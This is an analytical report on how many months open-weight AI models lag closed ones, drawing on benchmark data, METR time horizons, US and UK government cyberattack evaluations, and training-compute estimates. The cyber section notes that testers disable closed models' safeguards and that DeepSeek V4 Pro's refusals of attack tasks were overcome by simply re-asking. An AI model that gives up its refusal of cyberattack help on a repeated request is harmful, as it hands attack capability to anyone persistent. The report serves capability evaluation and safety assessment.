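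The same discussion covered DeepSeek V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, which was missing from the ARC-AGI-2 scores Ihle used. It had scored 46% in a government test, but under different conditions, so Ihle left that result out. By the reader's calculation, accepted in the reply, a comparable official score would have added lag readings of about five months and of eight to nine months from this one release. Ihle had expected V4 to shorten the lag more than it had so far.

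### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

Contamination is the most familiar explanation. Questions from public benchmarks circulate online, and a developer who doesn't filter them out trains the model on the answers. This shortens the measured lag only if open-weight developers filter less carefully than closed ones, since contamination on both sides would raise both sets of scores. Ihle takes the shorter lag on public benchmarks as a sign that open-weight developers do filter less, train towards the tests, or both.

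A developer can train towards a test without having its questions, by producing thousands of similar problems and keeping whatever raises the score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a pupil to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. This too shortens the measured lag if open-weight developers do more of it. Keeping the questions secret only partly prevents it, because developers can still practise on the same kind of task. Ihle therefore suspects that even private benchmarks make open-weight models look too good, and that the lag on real work is even longer. Large closed developers probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. Ihle labels this speculation, and the 17 benchmarks can't test it.

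Hosting has the opposite effect and lengthens the measured lag, mainly on private tests. A tester who wants to keep questions secret can't send them to a developer that might store them, so testers often run Chinese open-weight models through other companies that promise to keep no data. Some of those companies run the models with subtle faults that lower the scores, so the models cross each level late or not at all. METR used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, and had trouble with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, because the connection was unreliable. Ihle, METR and Epoch AI all choose hosts carefully, but small faults are hard to detect.

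Closed developers have also had better access to some of the private tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of its problems. The ARC-AGI questions are only semi-private, because testers have to send them to the closed developers' services, while open-weight models receive them through other hosts. If this access raised closed models' scores, they reached each score level earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag is too long. But this can't account for every long lag on private tests, since the study's audit mentions no such access for WeirdML, where the lag measured from o1-preview was more than 11 months.

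Counting only the first model to cross a level adds a bias called the winner's curse, because that model often got a lucky score. Suppose that ten closed models and two open-weight models all have a true score of 48%, that the level is 50%, and that luck typically moves a score by three points. The chance that at least one closed model crosses is about 95%, against 44% for the open-weight models. We would probably start counting a lag even though neither group was ahead. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so this bias lengthens the measured lag on both public and private tests. The effect is larger on private tests whose owners have run only a few open-weight models.

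The public and private benchmarks also differ in who ran them. Developers' own reports supply about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, Ihle added self-reported scores for five open-weight models by hand, and every open-weight crossing on that test comes from those scores. If the developers chose favourable settings, the measured lag on that test is too short for a reason unrelated to whether the test is public or private.

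A fairer comparison would use only benchmarks that one independent tester ran in the same way for all models. According to the study's own audit, the public ones are GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, and the private ones are WeirdML, SimpleBench (trick questions about everyday situations) and METR's time horizons. Even then, the two groups would test different skills. Ihle found the longest lag in the "reasoning" category, but all three benchmarks in that category are private, so the data can't separate the effect of the skill from the effect of secrecy.

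An open-weight model did very well on at least one private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of office tasks that involve producing spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. Kimi K3 scored 1,543, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, so the lag at release was at most 48 days. The previous Kimi model had scored 816. Artificial Analysis published these results six days before the weights were available, so it presumably used Moonshot's own service, where a faulty outside host could not have lowered the score.

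Kimi K3's result shows that secret questions don't automatically produce a long lag, but it is only one result against eight benchmarks, and the model came out two months after Ihle's study. Contamination and tuning probably make the lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks too short, while hosting, early access and lucky first crossings may make the lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones too long. For the kinds of task in these benchmarks, the true lag in May 2026 was probably between the two. The US government's tests on tasks that developers have not seen offer a separate check.

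### The lag in task length

A time horizon is a length of human working time, which means more to most people than a percentage. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

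The estimates are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had a horizon of 31 minutes, with an interval from 13 to 64. The central figure puts it 174 days behind at release, but the lag ranges from 42 days at the top of the interval to 342 at the bottom, even if the closed models' horizons are exactly right. The lag also depends on the required reliability. METR calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and by that measure R1 fell just short of o1-preview, at 4.3 minutes against 4.6. The first open-weight model in the data to match o1-preview was then an updated DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025, which makes the lag 193 days instead of 130. These lags could be too long, because METR spent only about one working day per model finding the set-up that brought out its abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

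Mozilla's estimate is shorter and covers more recent models. Its fit to METR's data gives a lag of about 4.4 months, from which Mozilla calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. In Mozilla's fit, the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. This conversion depends on the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long, and a ratio of 1.74 would mean a lag of only 2.9 months.

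The 4.4 months is best treated as a rough figure. Mozilla itself calls the calculation a simplified reproduction. It names Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of METR's tests, as a source, but *louismegatron's shortform* reports finding no Chinese model in that version. In May 2026, the latest open-weight model in METR's update log was Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. The fit also has the open-weight horizon doubling every 3.9 months, so open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months if both trends continued. That is weak evidence of catching up, because the data include so few recent open-weight models.

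A direct measurement of Kimi K2 Thinking gives a longer lag. A reader's comment under Ihle's study cites a 58-minute horizon for the model from METR's older tests. OpenAI's o3 was the first closed model in METR's data to pass 58 minutes, on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November, 204 days or 6.7 months later. This measurement covers only one model, but it doesn't rely on a fitted trend, and it is the better guide for late 2025.

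Louismegatron argues that Chinese models could match the best closed ones on METR's tests by trying each task twice, which would still cost less. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so two attempts at 50% would give 75%. But attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks of about two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third has even odds, a second attempt raises the overall success rate from 50% to about 58%. The user must also be able to recognise which attempt worked.

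Newer models are nearing the limit of what METR can reliably measure. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, and Mozilla puts Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at about 12 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses the difficulty of measuring newer models. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A task that every model fails can't be used to measure the lag, which is counted from the date a closed model first succeeds.

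### The lag in furniture assembly

Epoch AI's furniture test measures visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a machine-written news item, says the photographs show deliberate assembly mistakes, which the model must find by comparing the photographs with the instructions. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026, and Epoch AI puts open-weight models about seven months behind. DoNews identifies the open-weight model as Kimi K3.

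The best score on this test rose by about five percentage points a month, so seven months of average progress is about 36 points. This fast pace makes the measured lag less sensitive to noise. With 60 photographs, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about six points, or a little over a month of progress. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since photographs from the same build resemble each other.

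The result falls between Ihle's public and private figures, but it is weak evidence about other skills. In an earlier article, Epoch AI judged that AI's visual and spatial reasoning lagged its reasoning about text but was improving quickly. Open-weight developers may have put less work into images so far.

### Checking a lag that rests on one benchmark

A reader who meets a claimed lag from a single benchmark can ask these questions:

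1. Who chose the benchmark? By the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Someone who picked one of those 12 could report no lag at all.
2. Can the benchmark still tell the best models apart? RedMonk (2026) shows that DeepSeek had matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96% on GSM8K by late 2024. A tie that close to full marks doesn't mean equal ability.
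3. What counts as catching up? SemiAnalysis treats DeepSeek-V3 as having matched GPT-4o with a combined score of 94.1 against 95.5. Under a strict threshold at 95, the clock would still have been running.
4. Did the same tester run both models, with the same tools and number of attempts? It also helps to know the cost, since Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.
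5. Who could have seen the questions, and who hosted the open-weight model?
6. How many months would the lag change if either score moved by its margin of error?
7. Is the benchmark itself sound? In October 2026 Epoch AI announced four new benchmark reviews. It verified one benchmark and found the other three flawed. It lacked enough information to judge a further four.

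## Government tests on unseen tasks and on cyberattack skills

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on its own private test, and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. In its next general evaluation, in July, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with a closed model six months older. In tests of cyberattack skills that summer, the British government found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

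### How CAISI estimates a lag

CAISI chooses its benchmarks before it sees the results, so it can't drop the ones on which American models do badly. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyberattack skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers could not easily have trained on two of the nine. One is CAISI's own private benchmark, PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

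CAISI downloads an open-weight model and runs it on cloud servers it controls, with the settings the developer recommends. It then repeats at least one test whose score the developer has published, to check that the model is working properly. This removes the risk that a careless hosting company lowers the results. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) even used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, because the model scored 5–10% lower without it.

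However, CAISI's private questions stay in its hands only when it tests Chinese open-weight models. It tests closed American models through cloud services, which means sending the questions out. The ARC-AGI puzzles have the same one-sided secrecy.

To combine the results, CAISI uses a simpler version of the ECI's formula, without the slopes. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

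p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Leaving out the slopes means assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. In the May evaluation, each field had the same weight, however many benchmarks it contained. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning listed for V4 Pro, so it strongly influenced that model's result.

CAISI then plots ability against release date, draws a trend line through each country's record-setting models, and measures the time between the two lines. This gives the lag between China and the United States, which can stand in for the open-weight lag only while the best Chinese model is also the best open-weight model and the best American model is closed.

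### Reading the scale

The formula becomes easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to tenfold odds:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400).

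GPT-5.5 scored 1260, 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800. That gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on tasks where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, and 61% of the time where V4 Pro has a 10% chance.

The fourteenfold ratio in odds applies to single tasks, and the ratio for a whole benchmark is smaller. If V4 Pro solves a test's three tasks 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it averages 50%. The formula then gives GPT-5.5 an average of about 85%, which is five or six times the odds. The gap was similar on CAISI's main cyber benchmark, where V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, or about five times the odds.

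CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 259 days before GPT-5.5. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the closed frontier rose by 460 points in that time, or 54 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way equals about two weeks. That is small next to a lag of eight months, but it doesn't include the effect of choosing different benchmarks, which is much larger.

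### Eight months or two

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. But CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro, which means Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
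| PortBench (software) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |

V4 Pro is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks, and the eight-month lag depends on those three. On the last six it is never more than five points behind, and it is ahead on four of them, so those six results alone would support DeepSeek's view.

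The first three tests deserve more weight because DeepSeek left them out of its report and so had less reason to tune the model to them. The other six are also too easy to show much of a gap, since even GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by at most seven points. Secrecy can't fully explain the larger gap on the first three, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public. But CAISI built two of the three itself, and it estimated V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a sample of the tasks. Eight months is therefore a fair figure for difficult, unfamiliar work, but too long for the kind of question found in well-known science and mathematics tests.

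### The series since September 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which measured security and censorship instead of ability. The best American model beat DeepSeek-V3.1 on almost every ability test and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

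In December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56 on SWE-Bench Verified, against 67 for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. It scored 93 on one mathematics test, beating GPT-5, which was three months older. Its lag was therefore more than five months in software engineering and no more than three months in mathematics.

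On the cyber test Cybench, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40, so using Kimi's score to measure the open-weight lag would overstate it.

| Model | CAISI published | Level with | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | September 2025 | – | not given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | – | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 months |
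| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |

The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that open-weight models were catching up. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 estimate do not include ARC-AGI-2, one of the three on which V4 Pro had done worst. On PortBench, the private test that remained, GLM-5.2 scored 42, below V4 Pro's 44. Most of the other differences are a point or two. The exception is CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead, but V4 Pro's score was the one CAISI had estimated from a sample.

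Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, Opus 4.8 scored 61, and even the older Opus 4.6 scored 60. As with DeepSeek, the developer's claim held up much better on public tests than on the private one.

CAISI's two later assessments concentrated on cyberattack skills. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, and CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model on cyber skills.

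### Whether a US agency can judge foreign rivals fairly

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and a presidential plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI therefore has a reason to find a long lag, and nobody outside the agency can rerun PortBench to check its results.

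Politics may also affect which results are published. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August about CAISI's loss of two leaders in four months. He also asked about press reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some assessments. If officials hold back some results, the published series could mislead even if every number in it is right.

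Several facts make CAISI's results more credible. It chooses its benchmarks in advance and uses settings that suit the Chinese models. It also publishes findings that are unfavourable to American companies: V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model. The gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is about the same on ARC-AGI-2, which a private foundation runs, as on CAISI's own PortBench. Ihle, working without government backing, found an even longer lag on private benchmarks.

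The best check on CAISI's estimates is for cyber skills, where AISI, the British testing body, tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks from CAISI's. Both agencies found it level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind closed models on cyber and biology tasks. CAISI therefore doesn't seem to be overstating the lag, at least on cyber. Its eight-month figure for general ability has not been checked as directly.

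### Short cyber tasks and long ones

AISI uses two kinds of cyber test, narrow tasks and ranges. Each narrow task measures a specific skill, and 70 of them have been in use long enough to compare models over time. They vary from problems for people with some technical background to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. Ranges are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

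| | 70 narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6: 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5: just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5: 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5: over 7 months |

AISI's headline figure for the lag is four to seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the range suggests a longer lag, since it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier on cyber. The figure better describes the lag of GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models.

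The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The decrease is more believable here than in CAISI's series because AISI kept the same narrow tasks. But AISI has not published the 2025 results in detail, and the 2026 figure is based on two models.

These are release-day lags. AISI expects it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't look for the best set-up for each one. It also ran them through outside hosting companies, but faulty hosting probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's result on the narrow tasks, since CAISI reached the same conclusion on its own servers.

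### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. The overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The American models reached the benchmark's most serious outcome on about 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5.

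The agencies gave no lag in months, but their results limit what it could have been. In CAISI's July tests GPT-5.5 had scored 41% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 was still below that when its weights came out, 95 days after GPT-5.5, so on this benchmark it was more than three months behind. (The comparison is a little rough. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% earlier in July, so scores can shift by a few points between rounds.)

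A more generous measure is when a model first completes The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in April, and Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's weights came out 111 days after Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April. However, Kimi K3 was still less reliable than the best closed models, which succeeded six or seven times in ten, and this makes it much less useful to an attacker.

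Kimi K3 had come much closer to the frontier on general tests and office tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) may have caused Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattack skills.

### Why the lag is longer on long tasks

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a model completes each step of an attack with probability *q* and stops at its first failure. Over 32 steps, the average number it completes is

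*q* + *q*² + … + *q*³².

A model needs a *q* of about 92% to average 11 steps, as GLM-5.2 did. It needs 96% to average 17, as Kimi K3 did, and a little over 99% to match the American models' 28.5. Kimi K3 would therefore trail the American models by only three or four percentage points on a test of single steps, although it trails them by more than 11 steps on the range.

The sum is only a rough guide, because the steps aren't equally hard. By this formula, Kimi K3 should finish the range in a quarter of its attempts and the best American models in four fifths. Kimi K3 actually finished in one attempt out of ten, and the best American models in six or seven. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but we would expect this shortfall if the later steps are harder. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that those steps take longer sequences of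 actions and more specialist knowledge.

Compounding widens the score gap, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. If a single ability decided the results of both kinds of test, GLM-5.2 would match the same closed model on both. It matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the range, so the results must depend on more than one ability.

The narrow tasks may be too coarse. GLM-5.2 may be slightly less reliable than Opus 4.6, by an amount that is lost in the noise of 70 short tasks but becomes visible over 32 steps in a row. In that case, the range gives the more accurate lag. Alternatively, open-weight models may be worse at something that only long tasks need, such as keeping to a plan or recovering from mistakes. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, takes AISI's result as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise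 less well than closed ones.

GLM-5.2's runs don't fit either explanation perfectly. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A generally unreliable model should fail at points all along the route, so a stall at one step looks more like a missing skill. AISI says it can't tell from these runs whether the models lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to plan over a long period. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are far fewer ranges.

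The amount of computing a tester allows also matters more on long tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies METR's method to cyber tasks and estimates that the open-weight GLM-5 trails the closed frontier by 5.7 months. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. When it retried the tasks it had failed with a budget of ten million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), its horizon rose to 10.5 hours. Giving one model a bigger budget than the other could therefore greatly change the measured lag.

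AISI gave every model the same limit of 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, but a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though extra attempts help only if the failures are partly due to chance.

### What switching off the safeguards does

Closed models often refuse to help with cyberattacks, and a refusal would count as a failure in these tests. CAISI therefore tests American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters and monitors that a developer runs around a model. The refusals trained into the model itself stay in place for both Chinese and American models.

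Refusals hardly affected the open-weight scores. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests but never refused in a check on ten ExploitBench tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's narrow tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

With the safeguards off, the tests compare what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get from them. The difference can be large for Claude Fable 5, which hands risky-looking cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. In CAISI's July tests, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench with its own safeguards off, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. If Fable 5 without its safeguards would do at least as well as Mythos Preview, its lead over Kimi K3's 32% would be at least 25 points. For a member of the public whose requests all went to Opus 4.8, the lead would be about six points, and Opus 4.8's own safeguards could eliminate it.

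The published lags therefore start from the day the public got a closed model but use a score that the public can't obtain. Defenders with early access to unrestricted models can obtain that score, but they may have had access before the starting date. The lag is of little use for judging when people who want help with an attack can get it, because they may never have had the closed model's full ability and the open-weight release may be their first chance to get it. Tests without safeguards are the right ones for estimating how fast open-weight models would catch up during a pause, because their developers would have to match the ability itself.

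### Epoch's cyber index and the end of 2026

The six-to-seven-month lag on Epoch AI's cyber index, mentioned earlier, is based on GLM-5.3's score of 160 in October 2026. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.4 at 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165 in April. It warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch's estimate is longer than the four months AISI found for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks, largely because Epoch counted back from mid-October and AISI from the release date. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. If the weights came out around the end of August, Epoch's scores imply a lag of four to five months at release. Most of the difference between the two estimates is the time that then passed without a better open-weight model.

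Judging by a single benchmark could again have suggested no lag. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software weaknesses, but it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). In an analysis published through Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as having reached the kind of ability Mythos Preview showed in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had warned that this would happen. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview.

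Closed models had improved by then. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on the index in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described Zero Energy, a harder cyber range with stronger security and no planned route for the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every run they completed. Kimi K3's one success in July was on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with a planned route. The lag of open-weight models on Zero Energy can't be measured until one of them solves it.

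## Comparing the computing power used in training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). By this measure, the best open-weight models trail closed models by years. DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years earlier. But V3.2 scores about 20 ECI points higher than GPT-4, and closed models had first reached its level less than a year before its release. Estimating a lag in capability from a lag in compute requires knowing how fast training methods improve.

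### How researchers estimate training compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the estimate takes one line. Each token of training text costs about six operations per parameter, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

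Most large open-weight models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N must count only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on those 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion training tokens. Using all 236 billion would have made the estimate about eleven times as high.

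The other common method multiplies the hours of chip time by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieved. Epoch AI used both methods for Llama 3-70B. It got 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations from parameters and data, and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from Meta's 6.4 million chip-hours at an assumed 43% of top speed. The second estimate is more than 50% higher than the first, even though Meta had published nearly everything needed. Epoch AI settled on the geometric mean, 7.9 × 10²⁴.

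The inputs needed to estimate training compute are usually missing for closed models. Epoch AI's figure for the original Mistral Large rests on a press report that training cost under €20 million, and on guesses about the chips' rental price and how efficiently Mistral used them. The central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "speculative" and gives none for most of the recent closed models.

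These methods also don't count experiments or abandoned runs. When one model is trained on another's outputs, it isn't obvious whether its total should include the compute used to train the other model. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI's notes treat Flash's compute as implicitly including Pro's.

### The compute lag since 2023

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that open-weight models matched the training compute of closed ones after about a year. In the clearest case, catching up took 16 months from GPT-4's release. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B came close to GPT-4's compute in June 2024, with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Llama 3.1-405B passed it in July.

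The open-weight models that later overtook Llama used far less. These are Epoch AI's figures from May 2026:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
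| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-4 was trained with more compute than V3.2 and came out 993 days earlier, so V3.2 was at least 2.7 years behind in compute. OpenAI's o3 came out 229 days before V3.2 and scored higher on the ECI, so V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind in capability, or a little more if another closed model passed its score before o3.

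The compute lag depends on whether the comparison uses the largest open-weight model or the best one. Llama 3.1-405B used nine times as much compute as V3.2 but scored far lower on the ECI. Judged by the size of their training runs, the 2025 open-weight models in the table would seem to be a step backwards. Closed models have the same problem, since Grok 4 probably used several times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower.

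The best closed models seem to have kept using about ten times as much training compute as the best open ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, puts DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gives 4 × 10²⁵ as a guess for o1, the closed model it rivalled. A year later, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. Ho thinks the training-compute gap between open and closed models has grown, but not dramatically. Because the closed figures in both pairs are guesses, the data are consistent with either a steady ratio or a modest increase.

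### Effective compute

Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute builds that fall into the measurement. Pick a reference date, and let A be the number of times less compute a developer needs with the methods behind a given model than with those of the reference date. The model's effective compute is

E = A × C.

Two models with equal effective compute should be about equally capable, whenever their developers trained them.

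Suppose the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a figure discussed below. A would then have risen to about 130 between the releases of GPT-4 and V3.2. V3.2's 4.2 × 10²⁴ training operations would be equivalent to about 5.5 × 10²⁶ at GPT-4's efficiency, or 26 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. We would therefore expect V3.2 to score higher, as it does.

The same idea explains how the two lags can differ so much. Suppose closed developers always use *r* times as much compute as open-weight developers, that both sides multiply their training compute by *k* each year, and that everyone's methods become *g* times more efficient each year. Then

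compute lag = log *r* / log *k* years,

capability lag = log *r* / log(*k* × *g*) years.

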